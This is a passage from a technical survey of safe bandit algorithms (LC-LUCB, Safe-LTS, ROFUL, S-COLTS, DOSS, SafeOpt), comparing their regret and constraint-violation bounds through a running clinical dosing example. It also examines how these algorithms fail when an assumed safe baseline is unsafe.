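and it is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The weaker bound also applies if the margin is positive but unknown. For that case Amani and colleagues suggest a variant that estimates the margin during exploration and stops early if it can. The variant did better in their simulations, though they did not analyse its regret separately.

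(Amani and colleagues call the margin at the best action the "safety gap". It is not the same as τ − c₀, the safety gap of the known safe action.)

Later algorithms achieve √T regret without knowing any margin. However, the ones described below observe a noisy cost after each action, whereas Safe-LUCB has to infer costs from its losses. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) note that their algorithm keeps its better rate in the model of Amani and colleagues only in special cases, such as when all action sets are convex and the known matrix is the identity.

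### LC-LUCB exaggerates the possible reward

A separate exploration phase tests all directions equally, including those that could never be worthwhile. LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), from the same 2024 paper, has no such phase when the reward and cost of the safe action are known. It multiplies the radius of the reward confidence set by a factor α_r and leaves the cost confidence set unchanged. In the two-drug example, a factor of 2 would be enough to raise the optimistic reward of the new drug at a dose of 0.3 above that of the old drug, to 0.3 × (0.8 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.66. The clinic then gives the new drug, its half-width shrinks, and the certified dose rises towards 1. The wider reward set does not affect safety, because the certified set depends only on costs.

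Pacchiano and colleagues introduced these unequal confidence sets in 2020 for constraints on a policy. To show that a fixed factor is always enough, their 2024 proof compares the action the learner chose with a point on the way to the best action. It assumes that the learner knows a safe action x₀ and that every point on the line from x₀ to any available action is also available. (An action set with this property is star-convex around x₀.)

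Suppose the best action x* is not certified. Start from x₀ and move towards x* until the certified set ends. The last certified point is

x̃ = γx* + (1 − γ)x₀,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Write u for β_t‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹}, the uncertainty about x*. The pessimistic cost of x* is at most 2u above its true cost, once for the error in the estimate and once for the added term, and its true cost is at most τ. Because the learner knows c₀ exactly, it follows that

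γ ≥ (τ − c₀) / (τ − c₀ + 2u).

Rewards are at most 1, so the true reward of x̃ is below that of x* by no more than (1 − γ)(1 − r₀). On the other side, the wider reward set adds at least γ(α_r − 1)u to the true reward of x̃. This makes up for the loss whenever

α_r ≥ 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

The uncertainty u cancels because the loss and the bonus both scale with it, so the same factor works in every round. With that factor, x̃ has an optimistic reward at least as high as the true reward of x*. The learner chooses the certified action with the highest optimistic reward, so the optimistic reward of its choice is also at least that high, and the regret of safety is never positive.

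What remains is the gap between the optimistic and the true reward of the actions that the learner chose. In each round this gap is at most about α_r + 1 times β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. The sum of the terms ‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹} over T rounds is at most of order √(dT), up to logarithms, because each choice of an uncertain action makes similar actions less uncertain. Since β_t itself is of order √d, the regret is of order

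(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T,

again up to logarithms. The part d√T is the usual regret of optimistic algorithms in unconstrained linear problems, and the ratio measures the price of the constraint. With several cost limits the same bound holds with the smallest of the safety gaps. If the learner does not know r₀ and c₀, it can first play the safe action until it has rough estimates of them, at the price of some extra regret.

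The bound grows with the ratio, so learning is harder when the safe action has a low reward or a cost close to the threshold. The paper states in one sentence that a smaller ratio makes learning harder, but this contradicts the theorem and the rest of the text, and is presumably a slip.

The ratio can also make a problem look harder than it is. In the clinic with one drug and a known safe dose of 0.2, r₀ = 0.2 and c₀ = 0.1, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With a known safe dose of 0.58, the ratio is 0.42/0.01 = 42, although giving everyone this dose would lose only 0.02 per patient. The ratio is this large because 1 − r₀ is the gap between the safe action's reward and the highest conceivable reward of 1, which no permitted dose can reach. The proof needs only the difference between the best permitted reward and r₀. With that difference, the ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the first safe dose and 0.02/0.01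 = 2 for the second.

### A limit on what any algorithm can do

The 2024 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues also proves a lower bound. For any algorithm there are reward and cost weights for which the regret is at least

max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) ),

provided that the run is long enough. The first term is there even without a constraint. The second comes from the constraint, and it rises steeply as the safety gap closes. With r₀ = 0.2, a gap of 0.2 gives a value just below 1, while a gap of 0.01 gives about 380. This is a statement about the worst problem with a given safety gap. Other problems with the same gap may be much easier.

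If the safety gap is as small as 1/√T and r₀ is at most ½, the second term is of the same order as T, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero. This is because the learner needs about T observations to tell apart costs that differ by about 1/√T. With a larger gap of 1/(√d·T^(3/8)), every algorithm has regret of order at least d·T^(3/4) on some problem, compared with d√T without the constraint. The constraint can therefore change how fast regret grows with T, as well as the constant factor.

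The result is less conclusive when the safety gap is fixed. The constraint term in the lower bound does not grow with T, so d√T eventually exceeds it and the lower bound no longer depends on the gap. The upper bound for LC-LUCB still multiplies d√T by (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). The theorem does not settle whether a learner's regret must include that factor for the whole run. Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the gap should be squared in their lower bound.

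### Safe-LTS draws its optimism at random

Thompson sampling is an older alternative to confidence bounds. The learner draws reward weights at random from a distribution around its estimate and then acts as if they were correct. Safe-LTS, the safe linear version by Moradipari and colleagues, uses

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t,

where η_t is a random vector, and plays the certified action with the highest reward under θ̃_t. Only the reward weights are random. The certified set comes from the full cost confidence set as before, so an unlucky draw can lower the reward but cannot break the constraint.

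Thompson sampling has the same problem when the best action is missing from the certified set. The proof for the ordinary version requires that, with some fixed probability in each round, the chosen action's reward under the drawn weights is at least the best action's true reward. In early rounds the certified actions are short vectors, so the drawn weights have to be longer than the true ones to compensate. Moradipari and colleagues therefore enlarge the noise η_t so that, in any given direction, it exceeds 1 + 2LS/τ with a fixed probability, where an unconstrained problem would require only 1. With L = S = 1 and τ = 0.3, this threshold is about 7.7, which is also the value of α_r that the LC-LUCB theorem gives when the safe action is a dose of zero. Both algorithms therefore exaggerate the possible reward to the same degree, but LC-LUCB does so by a fixed amount and Thompson sampling does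 so at random.

The regret bound for Safe-LTS is of order d^(3/2)√T, which is √d times worse than the bound for LC-LUCB. The extra factor arises because a random vector that is often long enough in each single direction has a total length about √d times as large, and the proof has to allow for that full length. The constraint does not cause this, since the bound for ordinary linear Thompson sampling has the same extra factor. The analysis of Safe-LTS also needs a fixed convex action set that contains zero, whereas LC-LUCB allows the set to change with the context.

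In return, Safe-LTS can be easier to compute. After drawing the weights, it maximizes a linear function over the certified set, which is a standard convex problem if the original action set has a simple description. LC-LUCB maximizes a sum that includes the uncertainty term, and this can be intractable even when the action set is convex. It is tractable when the action set consists of finitely many line segments from the safe action, as with the clinic's two drugs. The learner then finds the largest certified dose on each segment and compares the end points.

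Simulations have not established whether Safe-LTS or LC-LUCB is better. Moradipari and colleagues report that the random draws in Safe-LTS expand the certified set faster than earlier safe algorithms based on confidence bounds. In the 2024 simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in a ten-dimensional problem, and on average over randomly generated problems. Each group tested its own algorithm on small artificial problems, and the 2024 results are averages of ten runs.

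### Choosing a direction first

In *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) avoid the fixed factor by having the learner choose a direction first and then a distance, which the earlier algorithms choose together. For the clinic, the direction is the drug and the distance is the dose. If the best action has a positive reward, it lies as far out in its direction as the constraint and the action set allow, because any shorter action would earn less. The learner therefore only has to find the right direction and the limit along it.

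Their algorithm, ROFUL, chooses the direction from an optimistic set, which contains every action that might satisfy the constraint:

⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ − β_t ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ τ.

ROFUL finds the action with the highest optimistic reward in the optimistic set, then scales it back towards zero until it is certified. For the new drug in the example, the data do not exclude a toxicity of zero, so the full dose of 1 belongs to the optimistic set and has an optimistic reward of 1.5. ROFUL picks the new drug, scales the dose back to 0.3, and learns from the result. The deadlock never arises because ROFUL includes the best action in its comparison even when that action is not certified.

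The fixed factor also makes LC-LUCB slower to abandon a disappointing new drug. Suppose the drug's benefit is only 0.4 per unit and its toxicity is still 0.3. ROFUL stops trying it once the half-width falls below 0.2, because even the full dose then looks worse than the old drug. With α_r at 7.7, LC-LUCB keeps trying it until the half-width is below about 0.035, which takes many more patients. The general regret bound that Hutchinson and colleagues prove for ROFUL doesn't show this advantage, since it has the same order in d and T as the bound for LC-LUCB. They report that ROFUL performs better than the fixed-factor approach when the constraint is not very restrictive.

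Their theorems do improve on earlier ones when the geometry is favourable. One such case is a problem in which every permitted action outside the best direction earns at least Δ less than the best action. For the original two drugs, Δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The number of rounds in which ROFUL chooses a wrong direction is then at most of order d² log²T/(τ²Δ²), treating the ceiling on the weights as a constant. If the learner knows Δ, it can stop comparing directions once it has played one of them often enough, and stay with that one. The regret of this variant is of order

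d²/Δ + √T,

up to logarithms. The term √T no longer contains the dimension, because finding the limit along a known direction is a one-dimensional problem, like the clinic's original search for its largest dose.

The other favourable case is an action set made up of finitely many line segments starting at zero. Hutchinson and colleagues give a separate algorithm for this case, Safe-PE, which works in phases and eliminates inferior options. Its regret is of order √(dT), which in 100 dimensions is a tenth of d√T, ignoring constants. They also extend both algorithms to constraints that require a linear function of the action to stay inside a given convex set.

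### What has improved since

Between 2019 and 2024, most of the progress was in the regret bounds. More recent work has reduced computation. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) point out in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* that most optimistic algorithms with strict constraints must solve an NP-hard problem in every round, which nobody knows how to do efficiently in general. Approximate versions are practical to compute, but their regret is larger by a factor of √d, which removes their advantage over Thompson sampling. Safe-LTS is already practical to compute, although the norm in the pessimistic cost makes its optimization slower than one with purely linear constraints.

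S-COLTS draws both the reward weights and the cost weights at random. It solves the resulting problem, in which the cost limits are plain linear inequalities, and then moves the solution towards the known safe action until the usual confidence set certifies it as safe. The drawn cost weights only help to propose an action, so safety still depends on the confidence set.

The algorithm has to coordinate its random draws. If each cost limit received its own independent noise, each would have a separate chance of excluding the best action, and with many limits one of them probably would. Gangrade and Saligrama use a single random vector, which they add to the reward weights and subtract from every set of cost weights. A draw that raises the best action's apparent reward therefore tends to lower its apparent costs. With a fixed probability, the best action meets all the drawn limits and has an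 apparent reward at least as high as its true reward. In their experiments with independent noise, the share of useful draws fell as the number of constraints rose.

| Algorithm | How it deals with a missing best action | Order of regret, without logarithms | Action set in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB (2019) | Explores at random first | √T with a known positive margin, otherwise T^(2/3) | Convex, with zero in its interior |
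| Safe-LTS (2019) | Enlarges the random noise on the reward weights | d^(3/2)√T/τ | Convex, contains zero |
| ROFUL (2023) | Picks a direction from an optimistic set, then scales back | d√T/τ | Star-convex around zero |
| LC-LUCB (2024) | Widens the reward confidence set | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T | Star-convex around x₀ |
| S-COLTS (2025) | Draws reward and cost weights together, then scales back | (1 + (r* − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d^(3/2)√T | Convex, contains x₀ |

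In the last row, r* is the expected reward of the best permitted action, so this bound uses the actual difference in reward instead of 1 − r₀. For the one-drug clinic, the factor is 3 whichever safe dose below the limit the clinic starts from. The bound still divides by the safety gap. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, all known regret bounds for linear problems in which the learner must satisfy the constraint in every round include a factor of this kind.

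## Can the learner start without a known safe action?

Every algorithm in the last section starts with an action it knows is safe before it has any data. A learner that must never exceed the threshold needs such an action. If the learner is allowed to exceed the threshold for a while, it can start without one, but it then has to limit the total violation as well as the regret.

### Why the first round needs prior knowledge

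In the first round, the learner can rely only on its designer's assumptions. Suppose a clinic has ten drugs at fixed doses and knows only that at least one meets the limit. However the clinic randomizes its choice, it picks some drug with probability at most 10%. If that drug is the only one that meets the limit, the first choice violates the constraint with probability at least 90%, so the clinic cannot guarantee safety for any δ below 0.9.

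The prior knowledge can be a bound on the model's parameters rather than experience with a particular action. The one-drug clinic can start with doses up to 0.3 knowing only a ceiling on the slope. Khezeli and Bitar make a similar observation about rewards. If the weights have a size of at most S, the reward of action x is at least −S‖x‖, so any action can serve as a baseline if the reward floor is low enough. A safe action obtained this way is only as reliable as the model behind it. For example, if untreated patients already had an average toxicity score of 0.2, a dose of 0.3 would have an expected cost of 0.35.

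The safe action must also cost strictly less than the threshold τ. If it cost exactly τ, the learner could repeat it forever but could not move towards any action that might cost more.

### Unrelated actions

Even a known safe action may not be enough. Suppose the clinic has an old drug with an expected benefit of 0.5 and a toxicity of 0.1, and a new drug with an expected benefit of 0.8. Each comes in one fixed dose. The new drug's toxicity is either 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.3, or 0.4, which exceeds it.

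As long as the clinic gives only the old drug, its records look the same in both cases, so the probability that it ever tries the new drug is the same too. If the toxicity is 0.4, a single trial is a violation, so this probability can be at most δ. If the toxicity is 0.2, the clinic therefore never tries the better drug with probability at least 1 − δ, and loses 0.3 of expected benefit per patient when that happens. With δ = 0.05, its expected regret over 1,000 patients is at least 285, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of patients.

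The same argument applies to any set of unrelated actions, which is why Pacchiano and colleagues rule out the per-action problem for ordinary multi-armed bandits. A limit on the average cost of a random choice is easier to satisfy. A linear model does not help by itself. If we write ten unrelated drugs as ten perpendicular vectors, their costs are linear, with one unknown weight per drug, but the learner can still test a drug only by giving a full tablet.

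### Moving out from the safe action

If the clinic can give the new drug in any dose, it can start with a small one. The general condition is star-convexity around x₀, which the analysis of LC-LUCB also requires. For every available action x, all the points

(1 − γ)x₀ + γx, with γ between 0 and 1,

must be available too. Convexity is a stronger requirement, because it applies to the line between any two actions and not only to lines from x₀.

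Under a linear model, the expected cost of such a point is (1 − γ)c₀ + γc, where c is the unknown cost of x. If no action can cost more than 1, the point is certain to be safe whenever

γ ≤ (τ − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

With c₀ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, the learner can go 22% of the way from x₀ towards any action x before it has any data. These steps also teach it about x, because it can subtract the known contribution of x₀ from the cost it observes. The remainder contains only 22% of c but all of the noise, so the learner needs about 20 times as many rounds as it would if it could test x directly. As the estimate improves, the learner can take larger steps.

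Gangrade and Saligrama give the example of several treatments, each with an adjustable dose. This set is star-convex around a dose of zero, and S-COLTS finds the most effective safe dose among all the treatments, though they add that a linear dose response is usually too simple. The problem would be impossible if each drug came only as a fixed tablet. Many decisions, such as whether to perform an operation, have no intermediate version.

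The learner will never identify an action as safe if its safe experiments give no information about that action. It can sometimes get past a gap in the available actions. If the clinic stocks a drug only in doses of 0.2 and 0.55, the learner can estimate the slope from results at 0.2 and eventually certify 0.55. But if a second, unrelated drug comes only as a full tablet, the learner can't certify it from any amount of data on the first, however harmless it is.

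When costs are nonlinear, unsafe actions can separate the learner from other safe ones, even though every setting is available. For example, a kitchen can hold food safely at a low or high temperature, but bacteria multiply in between. A learner that starts at refrigerator temperatures and goes up in small steps will stop at the edge of the dangerous range and never discover that hot food is also safe. It breaks no constraint, and nothing in its data shows that it has missed anything. To solve this problem, someone has to give the learner a second known safe action in the hot range.

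### Mixing a baseline with experiments

Khezeli and Bitar satisfy their floor on reward by taking gradual steps. The available combinations of treatments form an ellipsoid, so any blend of two combinations is also available. Their algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), explores by blending the baseline with a randomly drawn combination.

The size of the random share depends on the exploration budget b₀ − b, the gap between the baseline's guaranteed reward and the floor. Suppose b₀ = 0.4, b = 0.28, and the random combination's reward could be as low as −1. If its share of the blend is ρ, the blend's reward is at least 0.4(1 − ρ) − ρ, which meets the floor if ρ is at most about 0.086. Once the learner has established from data that the combination's reward is at least 0.1, the share can rise to 0.4.

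SEGE starts each blend from the safe combination with the highest guaranteed reward so far, so better treatments gradually replace the original baseline. In other rounds, it plays the combination with the highest estimated reward, if it can certify that the reward is above the floor. These greedy choices involve no optimism and might never test some treatments, so SEGE explores often enough to keep collecting data in every direction. Its expected regret is at most of order √T log T.

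### Giving every action the benefit of the doubt

If the constraint allows some violations, the learner can be optimistic about costs as well as rewards. Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, calls this approach doubly optimistic. For each action, the learner computes the lowest expected cost compatible with the data and excludes the action only if that cost exceeds τ. It then chooses the remaining action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

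The learner can start without a known safe action when the actions are unrelated, because it can try each one. Suppose a clinic limits toxicity to 0.3, the uncertainty about a drug's toxicity after n patients is 0.4/√n, and the estimates are accurate. If a drug looks attractive but has a true toxicity of 0.5, the clinic excludes it after about 4 patients, for a total violation of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the true toxicity is 0.32, exclusion takes about 400 patients, and the total violation is 400 × 0.02 = 8. Drugs just above the limit therefore cause the largest total violation, though the excess for each patient is small.

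Chen proves that with finitely many actions, regret and total violation both grow only logarithmically with T. The paper's motivation is clinical trials in which no patient should face undue risk. The method only partly meets that aim, because it must give a harmful drug to several patients before it can rule the drug out.

*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) applies the same principle to linear costs. Its algorithm, DOSS, needs no known safe action. In the one-drug clinic, DOSS would give the highest dose that might still be within the cost limit of 0.3. That dose is the limit divided by the lowest slope in the confidence set. If slopes from 0.4 to 0.6 are possible, the dose is 0.75, with an expected cost of 0.375. A cautious algorithm with the same data would give a dose of 0.5.

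As long as the confidence set contains the true slope of 0.5, the lowest slope in it is at most 0.5, so the dose is at least 0.6 and the clinic reaches or exceeds the limit with every patient. The excess cost shrinks roughly as β/√t, which adds up to about 2β√T. With β = 0.5 and 10,000 patients, as in the earlier example, the total excess is 100, or 0.01 per patient on average. The excess is much larger for the first patients. With no data, the clinic gives the full dose of 1, whose expected cost is 0.5.

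Gangrade and colleagues prove that when the action set is a polytope (a set with flat sides), the total violation of DOSS is of order √T, up to logarithms, and its regret grows as log² T. If the constraint only has to hold to within a fixed tolerance, the violation also falls to order log² T. In the clinic, the excess drops below 0.01 after about 2,500 patients, so a clinic that tolerates an excess of 0.01 would count no violations from then on.

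### Thompson sampling with less prior knowledge

DOSS requires too much computation to be practical except on small problems. Gangrade and Saligrama note that its usual approximation requires solving (2d)^(m+1) optimization problems in each round, where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of cost limits. With nine of each, that is more than three trillion. Their method, Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling, requires much less computation. S-COLTS, the variant from the last section, needs a known safe action. Two other variants can start without one but may violate the limits.

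E-COLTS assumes that some action has expected costs strictly below every limit (Slater's condition), but it does not need to know which one. It draws its cost weights at random, and under some draws no action appears to meet the limits. To make this rare, E-COLTS regularly explores by cycling through a fixed list of actions, which are not guaranteed to be safe. The number of exploratory rounds up to round t is roughly of order √t. In the other rounds, E-COLTS plays the best action under the drawn weights.

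R-COLTS assumes only that at least one action meets the limits. In round t, it draws several sets of weights, with the number of sets growing with log t. It finds the best action under each set, then plays the one with the highest apparent reward. With high probability, at least one draw makes the truly best action appear to meet the limits and to have at least its true reward, so the algorithm is optimistic without forced exploration.

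| Variant | What it assumes | Order of total violation | Order of regret, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | A known action strictly below the limits | Zero | (1 + Δ₀/Γ₀) d^(3/2)√T, plus a term in 1/Γ₀² |
| E-COLTS | Some unknown action strictly below the limits | d^(3/2)√T | The smallest value of (1 + Δ/Γ) d^(3/2)√T, plus a term in 1/Γ⁴, over all such actions |
| R-COLTS | Some action that meets the limits | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T |

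Γ is how far an action lies below the limits, and Δ is how much less it earns than the best permitted action. Γ₀ and Δ₀ are the values for the known safe action. All the bounds hold with high probability. The extra term for E-COLTS can be large. With a margin of 0.05, 1/Γ⁴ is 160,000, while 1/Γ₀² is 400. R-COLTS avoids this dependence on the margin but has to solve more problems per round.

Gangrade and Saligrama tested the variants on an artificial problem with nine dimensions and nine cost limits of 0.27 each. Over 50,000 rounds, a version without forced exploration or repeated draws had a median regret of about 600, but its total violation was roughly 3,300, an average of about 0.07 per round, or a quarter of the limit. So a violation that grows only as √T can still be substantial after tens of thousands of rounds. S-COLTS did not violate a limit in any of its 100 runs on the same problem.

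### The trade-off between regret and violation

No algorithm can keep both the regret and the total violation below order √T. After t patients, the clinic can locate the limiting dose only to within about 1/√t, so the next patient may receive too little and lose benefit, or receive too much. Over T patients these errors add up to order √T. Gangrade and colleagues prove this lower bound even for easy problems, in which the other corners of the permitted set are clearly worse than the best one.

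Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, find the same trade-off in a related problem. Each option must earn a minimum average revenue across all contexts, rather than stay under a cost limit per action. Their example is a film platform that wants to recommend what users like best but must also guarantee some revenue to every content provider.

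The lower bound starts from a problem with three options and three contexts. To earn its minimum, the second option needs half of the rounds in one context, although another option earns twice as much there. If the learner gives the second option half of those rounds, the constraint fails when that option earns slightly less than the learner thinks, and the platform gives up revenue when it earns slightly more. The learner cannot detect a difference of order 1/√T within T rounds, so for any algorithm there is a nearby problem in which regret plus violation is at least of order √T.

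The learner can choose whether to keep regret or constraint violation small. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give one algorithm with regret of order log² T and violation of order √T, up to logarithms, and a second with these rates swapped. Their constraint applies to averages, so the result does not transfer directly to a limit on each action. In the per-action problem, a learner with a known safe action and a suitable action set can keep the violation at zero and take all of the loss as regret.

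### When the safe action is not safe

The theorems assume that x₀ is safe, but in practice someone has to establish this. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest using a company's current strategy, and argue that its reward and cost are likely to be known. For clinical trials, Khezeli and Bitar suggest the best combination of treatments known so far. Both are sensible choices, but long use of an action shows only that nobody has noticed a problem with it. If nobody has measured the cost that the new constraint limits, the action may have exceeded the threshold for years.

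A small number of records is also weak evidence that an action is safe. Suppose the cost is 1 for a toxic reaction and 0 otherwise, and a clinic has seen no reactions in 30 patients. At 95% confidence, the clinic still cannot rule out a reaction rate of 9%, so if τ is 0.05, it cannot conclude from these records that the treatment is safe.

Even a careful measurement can fail if it was made on different people. Gangrade and Saligrama consider it unrealistic to assume that one action is safe in every context, especially by a wide margin. They think it more natural to start from a safe policy, which may choose a different action in each context. But the safety gap then also varies with the context, and without further assumptions it is hard to estimate for a kind of patient the clinic has never seen. The clinic can learn the gap by regression if patients keep arriving independently from the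 same population, but a baseline from another hospital does not meet that condition.

Suppose a dose of 0.5 is customary because a study found a slope of 0.5, which gives that dose an expected toxicity of 0.25. If the slope in the clinic's own population is 0.8, the customary dose has an expected toxicity of 0.4 and exceeds the highest permitted dose, which is 0.375. Every other assumption still holds, including that the slope is below 1.

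LC-LUCB handles this case worst. If the learner supplies c₀, the algorithm treats the cost in the direction of x₀ as known and estimates only the cost in the other directions. With a single drug there are no other directions, so the algorithm infers a slope of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, certifies every dose up to 0.6 and gives 0.6 to every patient. The toxicity readings average 0.48, but the algorithm never uses them. The version for unknown c₀ estimates the cost in every direction, but it starts by repeating x₀, and the bound on the length of this phase grows without limit as the safety gap shrinks to zero.

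S-COLTS does not need c₀ in advance. It repeats x₀ until the lower end of its confidence interval for the safety gap is at least half the upper end. When the estimate is accurate, this requires a gap of at least three times the interval's half-width. The true gap here is −0.1, so only an unlucky run of misleading readings could meet the condition. Otherwise, the algorithm gives x₀, the unsafe dose, to every patient.

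| Algorithm | What it takes on trust | What it does in the new population | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-LUCB, c₀ supplied | A dose of 0.5 costs 0.25 | Gives 0.6 to every patient | 0.48 |
| S-COLTS | A dose of 0.5 costs less than 0.3 | Gives 0.5 to every patient | 0.4 |
| Safe-LTS and ROFUL | A dose of zero costs nothing, and the slope is at most 1 | Start at 0.3 or below and approach 0.375 | Up to 0.3 |
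| DOSS | Some dose meets the limit | Starts at 1 and comes down towards 0.375 | From 0.8 down to 0.3 |

Safe-LTS and ROFUL do well here because they never use the customary dose. Safe-LUCB doesn't use it either, but a wrong ceiling on the slope could make it unsafe, because its exploration phase draws doses up to 0.3 for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the readings show. With SEGE, an overstated b₀ makes the exploration budget too large, so the blends can fall below the floor, and the baseline itself can too.

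The data that S-COLTS collects would be enough to expose the error. With a noise scale of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and typical readings, the upper end of its interval for the safety gap falls below zero after about 20 patients, which shows with high confidence that the clinic's baseline exceeds the limit. If the baseline exceeds the limit by only 0.02, this takes about 500 patients. The published algorithm computes the upper end in every round of this phase, but uses it only to decide when to stop repeating x₀. A designer could add a rule that stops the run when the upper end becomes negative, but would also have to decide what to give the next patient.

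## What happens when the cost function is nonlinear and its complexity unknown?

The algorithms described so far estimate the toxicity of an untested dose by extending a straight line. Toxicity may instead stay low over a range of doses and then climb, and a clinic that wants to allow for this needs a nonlinear model. Safe Bayesian optimization uses one called a Gaussian process. It certifies actions on the same principle as the linear algorithms, but its safety guarantee depends on a bound on the complexity of the cost function, and nobody knows how to obtain that bound in practice.

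### A Gaussian process as a model of the cost

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite list of points have a joint normal distribution. The clinic chooses an average curve, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the costs at two doses. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) ),

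where the length scale ℓ determines how far apart two doses can be and still have similar costs. With ℓ = 0.2, the correlation between the costs at doses 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.88. Between 0.2 and 0.8 it is only 0.01, so results at one of these doses reveal almost nothing about the other.

After t patients, the clinic's estimate of the cost at dose x and the standard deviation of that estimate are

m_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t,

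s_t(x)² = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

The vector y_t lists the realized costs, K_t holds the covariances between the doses already given, k_t(x) holds the covariances between x and those doses, and λ is the assumed noise variance. After one exact reading at dose 0.2, the standard deviation is 0 at that dose, 0.47 at 0.3 and 0.80 at 0.4.

The confidence band is m_t(x) ± β_t s_t(x), and the clinic can certify a dose x if the upper edge of the band is at most τ. With the kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩, these formulas give the same certified set as the linear algorithms.

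The standard deviation s_t depends on which doses the clinic has given, not on what happened to the patients. So a surprising result moves the estimate but does not widen the band unless the clinic changes the kernel.

### SafeOpt and its three sets

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, in 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. In the original problem, one function is both the reward and the safety measure. For example, the learner might try to maximize a patient's comfort without ever letting it fall below a floor. The steps below apply the algorithm to the clinic, which has a separate cost with a ceiling.

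SafeOpt starts from at least one known safe action and assumes that the cost changes by at most L per unit of dose. This number L is called a Lipschitz constant. In each round, the algorithm computes three sets:

- The certified set contains every dose x′ for which some previously certified dose x satisfies u_t(x) + L|x − x′| ≤ τ, where u_t is the upper edge of the band.
- The potential expanders are the certified doses that would certify something new if their cost turned out to be at the lower edge of the band.
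- The potential maximizers are the certified doses that could still be the best, because their optimistic reward is at least as high as the pessimistic reward of every other certified dose.

Suppose L = 1 and the band at dose 0.2 runs from 0.08 to 0.12. The upper edge is 0.18 below the threshold of 0.3, so the clinic can certify doses up to 0.38. If the cost were at the lower edge, the limit would be 0.42, so dose 0.2 is a potential expander.

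SafeOpt then picks the dose with the widest band among the expanders and maximizers. It can pick an expander even if its reward looks poor, so it avoids the deadlock of the two-drug clinic. If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt converges with high probability to the best action it can reach safely from its starting point. It still cannot cross an unsafe range, such as the one between cold and hot food.

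### Later variants and a test on hardware

SafeOpt mixes expanding the certified set with optimizing inside it throughout the run, while StageOpt (Sui et al., 2018) expands the set first and then optimizes. A variant by Berkenkamp and colleagues, popular in robotics, drops the Lipschitz constant and certifies actions using only the confidence band. Other versions handle several cost functions or let a robot switch to a backup controller during an experiment.

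Several variants of SafeOpt are designed to handle a large number of possible actions. SafeOpt needs a finite list of actions, so it uses a grid when the settings are continuous. With 100 values per setting, the grid has a million points for three settings and a hundred million for four. Kirschner and colleagues avoided a full grid by using random projections, and tuned a particle accelerator this way. Fiedler and colleagues also cite a medical use, the automatic tuning of deep brain stimulation.

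In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that uses SafeOpt's three sets. They ran it on a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to a motor-driven rotating arm, where the controller has to balance the rod upright. The learner tuned two of the controller's settings, starting from one pair known to be safe. Each experiment lasted 1,000 time steps, during which the arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its reference position and the rod within 45 degrees of upright. The pendulum never broke either limit in 20 iterations, and with the best settings the rod swung much less than at the start. This was a single run, and its band came from a different assumption than SafeOpt's, described later in this section.

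### Where the width of the band comes from

A kernel defines a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. It consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a function, written ‖f‖, measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. For a finite sum f = Σ_i a_i k(·, x_i), it is given by

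‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

The norm enters the proof because the value of a function at x equals its inner product with the kernel centred there, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩. Assume for the moment that there is no noise. The estimate m_t(x) is then a weighted sum Σ_i w_i c(x_i) of the true costs at the doses given so far, and its error is

c(x) − m_t(x) = ⟨c, k(·, x) − Σ_i w_i k(·, x_i)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most the norm of c times the norm of the other function in the brackets. That second norm is exactly s_t(x), so

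|c(x) − m_t(x)| ≤ ‖c‖ s_t(x).

The clinic can compute s_t(x) from the kernel and the doses it has given. The norm ‖c‖ belongs to the unknown cost function, so someone has to supply an upper bound B. With sub-Gaussian noise of scale R, a valid width is

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The second term covers the noise and is the only one that contains δ. No choice of δ can compensate for a B that is too small.

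The linear algorithms need such a bound too. For a linear cost, the RKHS norm is the length of the weight vector, so B is the ceiling S on the size of the weights. In the one-drug clinic this is a ceiling on the slope, which a pharmacologist could at least discuss, but B has no such everyday meaning for a general kernel.

### Two toxicity curves that agree at every tested dose

Suppose the clinic has given the doses 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, each to so many patients that the noise has averaged out. All the results lie on the line 0.5x. Two possible cost functions are:

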